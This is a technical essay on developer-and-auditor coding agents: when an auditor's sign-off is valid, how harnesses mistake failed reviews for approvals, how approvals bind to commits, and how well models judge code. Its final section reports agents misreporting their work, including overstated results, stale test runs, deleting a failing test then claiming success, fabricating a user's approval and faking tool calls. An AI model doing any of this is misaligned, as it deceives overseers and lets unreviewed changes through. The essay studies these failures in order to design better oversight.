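The auditor may also give in. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, had a reviewer and a critic discuss a code change that neither could edit during the discussion. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, and the critic withdrew the objection. Qiu and Gill then required the critic to say whether its disagreement rested on cited code or only on a concern, and required the reviewer to answer a concern with code. The system's score for matching human reviewers' comments, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.457 to 0.533. They tested the change on the same 100 code changes in which they had found the problem, so the gain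 might be smaller on new ones. The same rule is still sensible for a developer that disputes an auditor's objection.

Letting the auditor decide could avoid this negotiation. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a text-only reviewer that received a programming problem and a draft solution and wrote the final program itself, so the model that wrote the draft had no chance to object. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 of 116 programs and broke 13 that had been correct. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, it repaired 26 and broke 5. A right to refuse changes might have saved some of the broken programs, though a developer that gives in easily would not have used it.

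If the agents still disagree at the round cap, someone else has to decide. Qiu and Gill stopped each discussion after five rounds, and ShieldedShell's *Dual-agent loop*, a small developer-and-auditor tool, stops after five cycles by default. The University of Texas at Austin lecture sets no number, but it states that reaching the cap does not certify the work. If a blocker is still open, the agents stop and give a person the exact point of disagreement. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) also recommends a spending limit and a detector for lack of progress. The detector could end the exchange sooner if the same finding keeps coming back with the same answer.

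Some findings should go to a person at once. If the auditor believes the task itself rests on an unsafe assumption, the Texas protocol stops the work, and a person makes and records the decision. Design questions often need a person too. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, 42% of the rejected comments conflicted with a deliberate design trade-off or with the programmer's own preferences, and no test can settle those conflicts. A factual dispute like the one over `test_tenant_isolation` is simpler, because the person can put the old key back and run the test.

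## When a sign-off is valid

Anyone who relies on a sign-off needs to know whether a proper review took place and whether the auditor's judgement was right. The judgement is hard to check, especially if the auditor could not run the code. A harness can establish whether the review took place mostly from records, without analysing the code.

Suppose the auditor of the billing fix returns no findings. This is a valid sign-off only if the auditor received the whole submission, finished its review, and reviewed the version that is about to go into the main branch. Otherwise the sign-off is void, even if the fix is correct.

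### Six conditions for a completed review

OpenTerminalAgent is a program that runs coding agents from several companies behind one interface. After one agent finishes an instruction, an agent from another company critiques the completed work. The user already has the answer by then, so the reviewer can only advise, whereas an auditor can hold up the work. The program still has to decide whether a review happened, and it counts one as complete only if it meets every applicable condition on a list that Xu and Chen drew up and call a contract.

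| Condition | What it requires | Why it matters for a sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Separate resource pool | The reviewer uses a different subscription allowance from the agent it reviews | It hardly does, because this condition serves the study's cost figures |
| Bounded time | The review ends by a deadline, and a person can cancel it | A stuck auditor would leave the work neither approved nor rejected |
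| Restricted capabilities | The reviewer cannot change the work | The auditor might otherwise approve its own edits |
| Complete input | The reviewer receives everything the harness meant to send | The auditor cannot object to code it never received |
| Usable verdict and typed failures | The reply contains a real verdict, and each kind of failure has its own label | The harness could otherwise mistake a failure for approval |
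| Durable record | The harness stores how every attempt ended | Nobody could otherwise check an old sign-off after finding a bug in the harness |

Xu and Chen needed separate resource pools to find out when a review is worth using a second subscription's allowance. An auditor on the same subscription can still give a valid sign-off. An auditor using another company's model might notice different mistakes, but that affects the quality of its judgement, not whether a review took place.

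The other five conditions apply to any auditor. The researchers tested only the write restriction with real agents, and they tested most of the other conditions by making a simulated reviewer fail on purpose.

### Failed reviews that looked complete

Four tests gave the simulated reviewer only part of its input, which was 300,000 characters of made-up text. The reviewer received 1% of the text in one test, and 50%, 99%, and all but one character in the others. The early version of the program accepted the clean-looking verdict every time, while the repaired version labels all four reviews as failed deliveries.

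The harness has to reject a review if any of its input is missing, because it can't determine whether the missing text was important. Even 1% of the input is 3,000 characters, easily enough to hold all eleven changed lines of the billing fix.

The harness also failed to detect some cancellations. It detected those that came while it was sending input or reading the reply, but not those that came during reaping, the step in which a program collects the exit code of a process it started. In that case, it still recorded a completed review. If a person cancelled because the auditor had the wrong version, the verdict would still count. The harness now keeps checking for a cancellation or a missed deadline until it accepts the verdict.

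Xu and Chen found the last error later, when they tested the exact program version they were using to collect data. The harness counted a review as complete even if the reviewer printed a well-formed verdict and then exited with an error code. Such a verdict might be sound, but the harness can't determine what went wrong or whether it affected the review. It now requires both a zero exit code and a usable verdict. A zero exit code alone was never enough, because a process can end normally without returning any text.

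By then, Xu and Chen had started a follow-up study on which reviews an agent system could safely skip. The program had not stored the exit code of each attempt, so they could not tell whether the error had affected any of their 25 completed observations. They set aside those 25 and two pending ones, and started over. By 7 October 2026 they had eight new observations.

The new records contain the exit code, the start and end times, the reason the process ended, and whether the input arrived in full. They also contain the model name that each tool reported, because Xu and Chen found that the configured name did not prove which model had run. An attempt no longer counts if a required field is missing or mismatched.

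Each simulated fault was a single case, so the tests show that these errors were possible but not how often they affected real reviews. The tests also covered only one program, which Xu develops and whose source code is not public. Still, any harness that starts another program and reads its reply could easily have the same faults.

### Why a missing review does not mean "no objections"

An auditor that finds nothing wrong returns an empty list of findings. One that crashes at the start also produces no findings, and a poorly written harness may treat the two alike. The pseudocode for the exchange therefore first checks whether the auditor failed to complete its review. Otherwise, everything the developer submits during an outage at the auditor's model provider could pass without review.

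If the auditor is unavailable, the safe response is to stop. *UserSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents in conversations with simulated users, has a reviewer check the simulated user's next message and verdicts on the work. If the reviewer is unavailable, the run stops without sending the unreviewed message. The equivalent for a developer and an auditor is to retry the review or pass the work to a person.

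Other software's settings can undermine this. GitHub lets a team require certain automated checks before a merge. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check is satisfied if its status is successful, skipped or neutral. If the auditor's review is a required check and its status is "skipped", the merge can go ahead. The harness therefore has to report a missing review as a failure.

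Anyone with write permission can also set the status of a check, unless the team has chosen a particular app as the check's expected source. Without that setting, a developer agent with write permission could itself mark the auditor's check as successful.

### What completed reviews contained

A review can meet every condition and still contain nothing useful. Xu and Chen ran a pilot on 20 agent-written tasks that involved reading and analysing a real codebase without changing it, such as locating bugs or explaining a program's structure. It took 23 attempts to get 20 pairs of a complete answer and a completed review.

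Eight of the 20 reviews in the pilot contained at least one material finding, meaning one that would substantively improve the answer, for example by correcting a false technical claim. The 95% interval for this share is 19.1% to 63.9%, so the pilot gives only a rough idea of how often such reviews find something important. Failed reviews can also distort the figures. If the harness had counted five crashed reviews as clean, the share would have fallen from 40% to 32% with no change in the completed reviews.

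A Claude Opus 5 model decided which findings were material. It judged each answer and review once, without being told which models had written them, and had to check factual claims against the source code. No person checked its labels independently. In every pair, Claude had written either the answer or the review, so the labelling model was from the same family as one of the agents.

Claude's reviews of Codex had material findings in 2 of 10 cases, and Codex's reviews of Claude had them in 6 of 10. Xu and Chen do not treat this as a ranking, because the two groups had different tasks and answers.

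The pilot provides even less evidence about sign-offs on code. Its tasks involved no code changes, and the labels covered only what the reviewers raised. Some of the 12 reviews without a material finding may have missed serious errors, so the pilot can't be used to estimate how often an auditor gives a false approval.

### Tying the sign-off to one version

Even a complete review is no use if it covers the wrong version. The usual identifier for a version is its commit hash, which changes if someone commits even a one-character edit to any file. The harness can store the hash with the sign-off and later compare it with the current one. As with the recorded diff, this works only if new files are included in the commit.

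Storing hashes of only the files the auditor was shown can miss changes to other files that the run reads. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, tested this on the history of 20 public repositories. In each, Hossen picked a file that somebody might approve, such as deployment instructions, and traced which other files the run would read. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed the chosen file or another file the run would read. In 296 of these (54.6%), all part of ordinary development, the chosen file was unchanged, so a check on that file alone would have missed the change.

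The share is probably lower in many other projects, because Hossen chose cases in which the approved file relies on other files. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. But a single missed change can be serious. In a local copy of one project, Hossen edited one line of a settings file and cut the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved policy file hadn't changed, so a check on that file passed.

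A harness could instead store hashes for a list of relevant files, but then the list has to be right. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to name the files, and 59 of 62 records covered everything they should. Two records for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services, left out all 42 Terraform files. These faulty records looked as well-formed as the good ones. Using the whole commit avoids this problem, but any later commit then cancels the approval, even one that only corrects a typo. That is reasonable for a single change about to be merged, but for permission to run the same command for several weeks, Hossen recommends a narrower list from a source the harness can check.

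A commit hash also doesn't cover anything outside the repository. If each build of the billing program downloads the newest version of a date library, a later build of the approved commit could behave differently.

A sign-off needs more than a hash, because the harness also has to know who gave it and what it permits. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe a system of coding agents used to develop MewDesign, a commercial design product. People approve the important steps, and the system treats each approval as a receipt `r`. It compares the receipt with the current state of the work, `G`:

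```
valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor)
            ∧ r.target = target(G)
            ∧ r.version = H(G)
            ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope)
            ∧ ¬r.consumed
            ∧ fresh(r, G)
```

The receipt is valid only if all six conditions hold. The approver must be on a trusted list. The receipt must name this piece of work and this environment, and its version must match the newest commit, called the head and written `H(G)`. The action must be within the receipt's scope, and the receipt must be unused and unexpired.

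Pang and colleagues apply the version rule to evidence as well, so a test result for one commit doesn't count for the next. An auditor's sign-off could use the same fields, but the harness should fill in the actor field, because otherwise a developer could write a receipt in the auditor's name.

### How an approval goes stale

GitHub has an optional rule that cancels outdated approvals. When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records the diff at that moment. If the diff later changes, GitHub dismisses the approval as stale and blocks the merge until someone approves again. The diff can change when the developer pushes a new commit or when someone else merges a related pull request into the main branch.

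Whether a sign-off is valid also depends on the code underneath the diff. The merge base is the last commit that the developer's branch and the main branch share. If it changes, the same eleven lines may sit on top of different code. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) extended the rule to changes in the merge base, though approvals usually remain valid if the new merge base brings in no new changes.

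The same update fixed two other weaknesses. Previously, a user could create a merge by hand, add unreviewed changes to it, and push it to a protected branch. GitHub also used to combine approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit and had the same target, but an approval now counts only for its own pull request.

The rule for stale approvals helps only if a team turns it on. By default it doesn't apply to administrators, so an agent working through an administrator's account could get around it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends turning the rule on, because buggy or malicious code could otherwise reach the main branch without review. The UK Health Security Agency's standard, *Branch protection rules*, makes the rule compulsory and forbids anyone from bypassing the required pull requests.

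The agency also requires GitHub's rule that someone other than the person who pushed the latest changes must approve them. The developer and auditor agents therefore need separate accounts, because GitHub treats a shared account as one user.

### The gap between approval and merge

Even a harness that checks the version can merge the wrong one if it checks too early. The billing fix could go wrong within a few seconds:

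| Time | What happens | Newest commit |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The developer submits the fix, and the auditor starts reading | A |
| 14:06:00 | The auditor returns no findings | A |
| 14:06:01 | The harness confirms that A is still the newest commit and records the sign-off | A |
| 14:06:02 | The developer tidies one more line and pushes the change | B |
| 14:06:03 | The harness asks GitHub to merge the pull request | B |
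| 14:06:04 | GitHub merges B, which the auditor has never seen | B |

The rule for stale approvals would normally prevent this merge, but only if the team has turned it on and the harness's account is not exempt.

An automated reviewer for the build tool Bazel could have merged a commit it had not reviewed. Before approving and merging a pull request, it checked that the newest commit had not changed since its analysis began. But its request to merge did not name a commit, so GitHub would merge whichever was newest at that moment. The fix, described in Bazel's *bcr-pr-reviewer*, was to include the reviewed commit's hash in the request. This was a precaution, and the description mentions no case in which the wrong commit was merged.

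If a merge request includes a hash, GitHub refuses the merge with a "409 Conflict" error when the newest commit doesn't match. In the timeline, the request would name A and GitHub would refuse to merge B. The command-line option `--match-head-commit`, documented in GitHub's *gh pr merge*, serves the same purpose. Having GitHub compare the hashes as part of the merge is safer than adding another check to the harness, because the developer could push a change between the harness's check and the merge.

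Pang and colleagues report one real case in which their system did not reuse an old approval. A person approved an exact version for testing at 13:52, and by 14:16 the system had confirmed that it was running properly in the test environment. At 14:59 a review led to a new commit, which cancelled the approval and the test evidence. The system opened a replacement pull request two minutes later. At 15:56 the reviewing agent found that the automated test results still referred to an earlier state of the target branch, so it stopped without accepting them.

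This is a single episode at one company, and the system's main designer also analysed the records. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the state could still change after their system reads it and before it writes its decision. The strict rules also delayed work earlier in the same case. A person approved the plan at 05:59 but added extra words to the required phrase, and work began only after an exact approval at 08:03.

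## What an auditor can judge by reading alone

An approval can be wrong even if it covers the whole submission and the right version. The risk depends partly on what the submission claims. An auditor that cannot run code can check some claims directly from the text and others by working through the code by hand, but some claims depend on facts that the code does not contain.

### Sorting the claims in one submission

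Suppose the billing program sometimes fails to charge a customer because the payment company's server takes too long to answer. The developer changes the function that sends the charge, so that it tries again after a timeout:

```python
def charge(card, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return http.post(PAYMENT_URL, {"card": card, "amount": amount})
        except http.Timeout:
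            if attempt == 2:
                raise
```

`http` is the library the project uses to send web requests. The old function called `http.post` once, without a loop. The developer also adds a test that swaps `http.post` for a stand-in, which raises `http.Timeout` on the first call and returns a receipt on the second. The test passes if `charge` returns the receipt.

The auditor can confirm by reading that the function makes at most three attempts. `range(3)` limits the loop to three passes, and after the third timeout the function raises the error to its caller. This check requires only the diff, so a text-only auditor can do it too. But if the code that calls `charge` also tries three times, the payment company could receive nine requests. The auditor needs to be able to search the repository to look for such a caller.

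To decide whether the new test fails on the old code, as a useful test should, the auditor has to trace what each line would do. The old function calls the stand-in once, gets a timeout and passes the error on, so the test should fail. This trace is good evidence, provided the stand-in replaces the right function.

The code alone doesn't show whether the installed library raises `http.Timeout` when the server fails to answer. Suppose older versions do, but newer ones raise `http.ReadTimeout`, which the `except` line does not catch. With a newer version, the program would never retry. The new test would still pass, because its stand-in raises `http.Timeout` no matter what the library does. The developer could run every test, truthfully report that they all pass, and still be wrong about the repair. Checking the repair requires running the installed library against a server that does not answer.

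An auditor can narrow this gap a little. Many projects keep a lock file, which lists the exact version of each library, and a harness could also let the auditor read the library's source code. But the versions installed on the machine may differ from those in the lock file. A text-only auditor has only what its model learned about the library in training, which may come from a different version.

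| Claim | How to settle it | What the auditor needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `charge` makes at most three attempts | Read | The diff | The library may retry by itself |
| No caller adds retries of its own | Read | A search of the repository | A caller may be in another project |
| The new test fails on the old code | Trace | The test, its setup and the old function | The test runner may skip the test |
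| The installed library raises `http.Timeout` | Run | The installed version and a silent server | Customers may get a different version |
| The older tests still pass | Run | A full test run on this exact version | The tests may not cover the change |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who has a compact diff and passing tests but may still not know whether another run would give the same result, or whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour. An auditor of the retry can answer the question about behaviour by reading the test, which uses the stand-in and so never runs the real library. The auditor can't tell from reading whether the test would pass again.

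### How well models judge code they have not run

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques of code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Researchers have since built many execution-free verifiers, which score code without running it, and usually measure them by AUC, the chance that a verifier scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect verifier has an AUC of 100%.

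*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a text-only verifier that reads the full record of a developer agent's work. Such a record normally includes command output, so this verifier has more evidence than one that sees only a diff. Its AUC was 75 to 78% on attempts by three developer models at SWE-bench Verified. Given one correct and one wrong attempt, it would therefore score the wrong one higher about a quarter of the time.

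These records are long. Only 12.5% of them fit in a verifier's context window of 32,000 tokens, while 99.5% fit in a window four times as large. A harness that shortens records to fit a smaller window may therefore cut evidence the auditor needs.

A verifier that reads files can use evidence that is not in the record. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first writes two to four questions about a change, such as where in the repository the fix should take effect. A separate agent searches the files for an answer to each question, using tools such as `find` and `grep`, and the verifier then scores the change. Its AUC was 81.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 72.1% on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, another set of software repairs. On the same sets, an older verifier from the R2E-Gym project had AUCs of 64.3% and 55.1%, and GPT-5.4, without special training as a verifier, had AUCs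 of 75.9% and 59.5%.

Dockerless has a large advantage over an ordinary auditor because it also receives a reference patch, a fix already known to be correct. With the reference patch but no questions, it still reached 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified, so searching the repository added less than three points.

The search can matter more in a single case. One change to the plotting library matplotlib was correct but looked quite different from the reference patch. A verifier that did not search the repository scored it 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dockerless searched the repository, confirmed that the fix reached the code for both the horizontal and vertical axes, and scored it 0.996. Zeng and colleagues call this case representative. It is consistent with other work: *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that checks that don't run the code are sometimes sensitive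 to style and other surface features.

The scores from the two projects are not comparable. Both tested the DeepSWE verifier on SWE-bench Verified, but its AUC was 73 to 76% in Shum and colleagues' tests and 66.7% in Zeng and colleagues' tests. The developer models were different, so a verifier's score probably depends a good deal on which model's mistakes it has to find.

An AUC also doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly approve work, because that depends on the score at which the harness accepts it. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. Their AUCs differed by 9.5 points, and the verifier with the lower AUC often gave high scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones, so no passing score would have separated them well. An auditor normally gets one submission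 and must approve or reject it, so a verifier's success at choosing among many attempts is weak evidence that it could do the auditor's job.

Judging is easier if someone else has run the code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, a security checker in which one model proposes attacks, the system runs them against the changed program, and another model judges the recorded behaviour. GPT-5.2 was right 87.99% of the time when it judged these records and 61.16% of the time when it judged source code, and judging source code also took more tokens. Judging source code is harder because the model has to consider everything the program might do, rather than decide whether one run broke a security rule. A run that breaks no rule therefore doesn't show that the program is safe, but the comparison suggests how much an auditor loses when it has only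 the code.

### Reviewers that could run code

The most detailed false-approval and false-rejection rates come from an experiment whose reviewers could run code, so the rates do not measure reading alone. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review finished work by the same ten models. Each reviewer started in a fresh container and was not told who had written the code. It could write and run tests, and it had up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool use to accept the work, reject it or abstain.

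Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten authors and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same author. Hidden tests had already determined which implementations were correct. A reviewer told a pair apart if it rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one.

| Reviewer | Wrong work approved | Correct work rejected | Pairs told apart |
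|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

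The GPT models rejected much more of the wrong work than the other models did, but they also rejected about half of the correct work. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 made very different mistakes, but neither was much good at telling correct work from incorrect work.

In 94 to 98% of reviews, the reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code, but they rarely helped. Depending on the model, only 2 to 13% of these test suites failed the wrong version and passed the correct one. In a separate check, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the human developers' correct code passed only 30 to 56% of their suites. A reviewer that misunderstands a request will write tests based on the same misunderstanding, so running them can't correct it.

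The specifications may sometimes have been at fault. Language models wrote them from the hidden tests, and although three models had to agree that each was adequate, no human has checked them yet. If a specification left out a detail, an auditor could accept work that fails the hidden tests. The mistakes were also hard to find because the developer had already submitted the work as finished. This makes the test realistic, since an auditor in ordinary use sees only work that the developer considers finished.

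The three GPT models were also much more lenient towards their own code. They accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52% of those by other models, though nobody had told them which were theirs. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. For most of the other reviewers, who had written the code made little difference. An auditor from another company may therefore help, but this would change very little for a reviewer that accepts 94% of wrong implementations regardless of which model wrote them.

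The experiment had no group of reviewers that could only read, so it can't show how much running the code helped. Still, the same models probably wouldn't do much better with fewer tools. The critic described earlier, which could run checks, did raise the share of solved tasks by several points. But that experiment measured the work after the developer had responded to the critic's findings, and a reviewer's objections can be useful even if its final verdict is unreliable.

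### An auditor with no tools

*RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used an unusual coding task, in which the developer wrote short programs that controlled a robot arm, mostly in simulation, to move objects such as bowls and bottles. The auditor had no tools and could not run anything or reach the simulator. It read each plan and each piece of code before the code ran. After each test of a step, it received the executed code, part of the printed output, a separate verifier's opinion, and the first and last camera pictures. It saw no pictures in its other reviews.

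This auditor could also rewrite plans and code before they ran, so it had more power than an auditor that can only object. Over 300 trials, it rewrote 67.3% of the plans and 48.5% of the code drafts. After a step had run, the auditor could only recommend whether to keep it, and the step stayed in the program only if both the verifier and the auditor approved.

The auditor's rewrites seem to have caused few failures. In a version of the system with the original library of robot skills, 75 of 180 trials failed, and Liu and colleagues traced two of these, with low confidence, to errors that the auditor's rewrite had introduced. They also describe seven failures, most of which ended at a check of an object's position that could never pass. These failures resulted from faulty documentation and from reviews in which the auditor asked for that check. An auditor with access to the simulator might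 have noticed that the check always failed.

In the full system, which had an improved skill library, 40 of 300 trials failed. Liu and colleagues checked 13 of these for errors made by the review system and found none. The low count of harmful rewrites is encouraging, but the search for them was incomplete, and the same model wrote and audited the code.

False approvals were more common. With the original skills, the system approved every step of 141 plans that ran, but 54 of the finished tasks (38%) failed the benchmark's own check, so at least one approval in each of those plans was wrong. With the improved skills, 22 of 147 (15%) failed. The auditor's instructions were almost the same in both cases, so most of the improvement probably came from better work by the developer. A false-approval rate measured with one developer may therefore not hold for another.

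The version with the original skills solved 105 of 180 trials, compared with 71 for the system it was based on. The gain can't be credited to the auditor alone, because the planning rules and the number of attempts also changed, among other things, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the system without its auditor.

### Checks that cover too little

One of the robot's tasks was to put tomato sauce in a basket. The planner found no object with that name and chose a bottle instead. The robot moved the bottle correctly, and the system approved all eight steps because it judged each one only against that step's goal. The benchmark's check then reported that the task was incomplete. The auditor already had the information to find the mistake, but it identified the choice of object as the error only after learning this result. The next plan used the right can.

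Earlier systems showed this kind of shallow checking too. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 200 tasks in seven systems of cooperating agents and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. Three types, which together made up 21.3% of the failures, concern verification: the agents stop too early, check incompletely (as with the bottle) or not at all, or check and reach the wrong conclusion.

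The 21.3% probably understates the problem, since any other type of mistake that reached the user had also got past whatever check the system had. ChatDev, one of the systems studied, has both a reviewer and a tester, but it produced correct programs for only a third of the tasks. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the exact shares are out of date. MAST also can't show how often a check misses a mistake, because it sorts failures and does not give a reviewer matched right and wrong work. Cuadron and Gupta did give reviewers matched work, using newer models, and their results suggest that shallow checking persists even when a reviewer tests the code.

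A reviewer may accept fewer wrong repairs if it works out the right result before looking again at what the repair produces. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that has an agent review its own repair in this order, after first restating the request with the exact inputs and expected outputs. According to the prompt, wrong repairs most often survive because the reviewer takes the expected answer from "what the current code returns". Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize agents that review a repair under the same interpretation that produced it, in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*.

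The agent in that prompt can also write and run a small test, but an auditor that only reads can still follow the first step. For the retry, before opening the diff, it would write down what should happen to the customer's money if the payment company refuses the card, never receives the request, or takes the money but doesn't reply in time.

### What reading finds that tests miss

If the payment company takes the money but replies too late, `charge` times out and sends the request again, and the customer pays twice. The submitted test can't detect this because its stand-in for the payment company never takes any money. An auditor can see the problem in the code, since the request has no identifier by which the payment company could recognise a repeat. The task itself may be wrong if it requires retries without such an identifier. In that case, the developer has followed the task exactly,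 and tests written from it will pass.

Reading can also expose careless design. If the loop printed the card number to a log after each timeout, every test could still pass, but an auditor could see the leak in a single line of code. An auditor can also notice cases that nobody thought to test, such as a refused connection, which may raise an exception that the code does not catch.

The experiments give this argument some support. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from real projects are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the problem they are meant to check. When their text-only verifier chose the best of 32 attempts by one developer model, the share of solved tasks rose from 51.6% to 62.0%, compared with 54.6% for a method that ran model-written tests. Reading the code therefore worked better than running those tests, though the tests may have been wrong.

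Shum and colleagues got the best results from training a coding model when its reward combined test results with the text-only verifier's score. That model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when the reward used test results alone. With the verifier's score alone, the model improved quickly at first but did less well later, which the researchers attribute to errors in the scores.

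Zeng and colleagues nearly replaced tests as the source of training rewards. A model trained on scores from Dockerless solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for one trained on test results. This is good evidence that reading captures much of what tests measure, at least when there is a reference patch to compare against. But individual errors matter less in training, which uses thousands of attempts and here averaged several scores for each reward, than in auditing, where a single false approval can put a wrong change into the main branch.

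GPT-5.2's 61% accuracy on source code is a reason for caution about security judgments. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, panels of model judges assessed each repair in a separate copy of the repository, where they could also build and run the code. Researchers then examined the cases in which the panel and the tests disagreed. In some cases, they added tests for incomplete repairs or removed checks that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In others, the judges were wrong, and the researchers corrected the judges' instructions.

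An auditor that can only read could contribute to the same process by asking for a test of what it suspects. For the retry, it could ask for a stand-in that records a payment for every request it does not recognise as a repeat, then raises `http.Timeout`. When `charge` gives up, the stand-in should have recorded one payment, but with the submitted code it would have recorded three. The auditor can predict this from the code, but the developer still has to write the test, run it and report the result.

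## When the developer is the only source of test results

Suppose the developer adds an identifier to each charge, runs the test the auditor asked for, and reports that the stand-in recorded one payment. The auditor now has some evidence, but all of it is text from the developer, which chose the command, when to run it and which lines to quote, and may have retyped them. The auditor can check whether those lines are consistent with the code and each other, but a mistaken report can also be consistent, so this check does not show that the code is correct.

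The harness could attach the test output directly, which would prevent the developer from misquoting it, but the developer would still decide what to run and which run to submit. If a test fails twice and passes the third time, the developer could submit only the third run. The log would be genuine, but the auditor would not learn that the test is unreliable.

### How a test report goes wrong

False reports by coding agents usually claim more than a genuine result proves. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded work between programmers and coding agents. They looked for cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes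 alongside real edits and passing tests.

A developer may report a test result that belongs to an older version of the code. In one session, an agent pushed a fix for a production service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check, but the result named an older commit, which showed that the new build had not started. The mismatch was harder to spot in a case from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports in both practice cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run.

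A partial run can also be mistaken for a complete one. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin and tested its startup with a mock client, a stand-in for the real services. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The mock client was a sign that the run had covered only part of the startup. In an ordinary test suite, the sign is often a low count, such as 12 passed tests in a project with 300.

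Sometimes the developer reads a failure as a success. Another agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for errors and bad formatting, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print this line even when it finds problems, and a later check found a formatting error. The filter in the command was the sign that the report might be wrong. A filter can also hide a failing exit code. When one program passes its output to another, the usual Unix shells by default report only the last program's exit code, so if the filter succeeds, the shell reports zero, the code for success, even when the check failed.

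Tests can also fit the code instead of the task. Suppose the developer of the billing fix treats every fourth year as a leap year and writes a test that accepts 29 February 2100. The test passes, even though 2100 is not a leap year, because its expected result comes from the code rather than the calendar. Cuadron and Gupta noticed that agents test what they wrote, not what the user asked for, and believe a request is complete once those tests pass. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, includes a submission whose only test passed, the agent reported, but which failed all three of the benchmark's hidden tests.

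A developer can also make a test suite pass by removing the test that fails. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an agent deleted an integration test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the integration tests. The deletion would be easy to see in the recorded diff. But crude tampering may be uncommon. The agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected in a task that asked for new tests, but they never added a marker to skip a test, and their code never passed its tests while failing the original ones.

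The developer may also report evidence that doesn't exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion and made up a quotation from the user giving it. Zhang also found agents that falsely claimed approval from review agents. A developer could invent test output in the same way, which is easiest to recognise when the output names a test file or a commit that doesn't exist.

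Some false records are deliberate. In one incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 session records, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). An agent that sets out to deceive can make its evidence agree with the files, so the auditor can't count on finding careless mistakes.

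### Signs that an auditor can find in the files

An auditor that can read files can compare the developer's report with the repository. This reveals more when the report is specific, since "all tests pass" gives the auditor almost nothing to compare.

| What went wrong | Possible sign | What a file-reading auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The run used an older version | The log names another commit, or an error message points to a line that has since moved | Find the mismatch, if the log contains such details |
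| The run was partial | The command names one test file, or the number of tests is too low | Compare the log with the test files |
| The developer read a failure as a success | The command filters its output, or the exit code is missing | See that the verdict is missing, but not find out what it was |
| The tests fit the code | The diff deletes a test or loosens it, or an expected result contradicts the task | Find most of these by reading |
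| Nobody produced the output | The log names a missing file or an unknown commit | Find the contradiction, if there is one |

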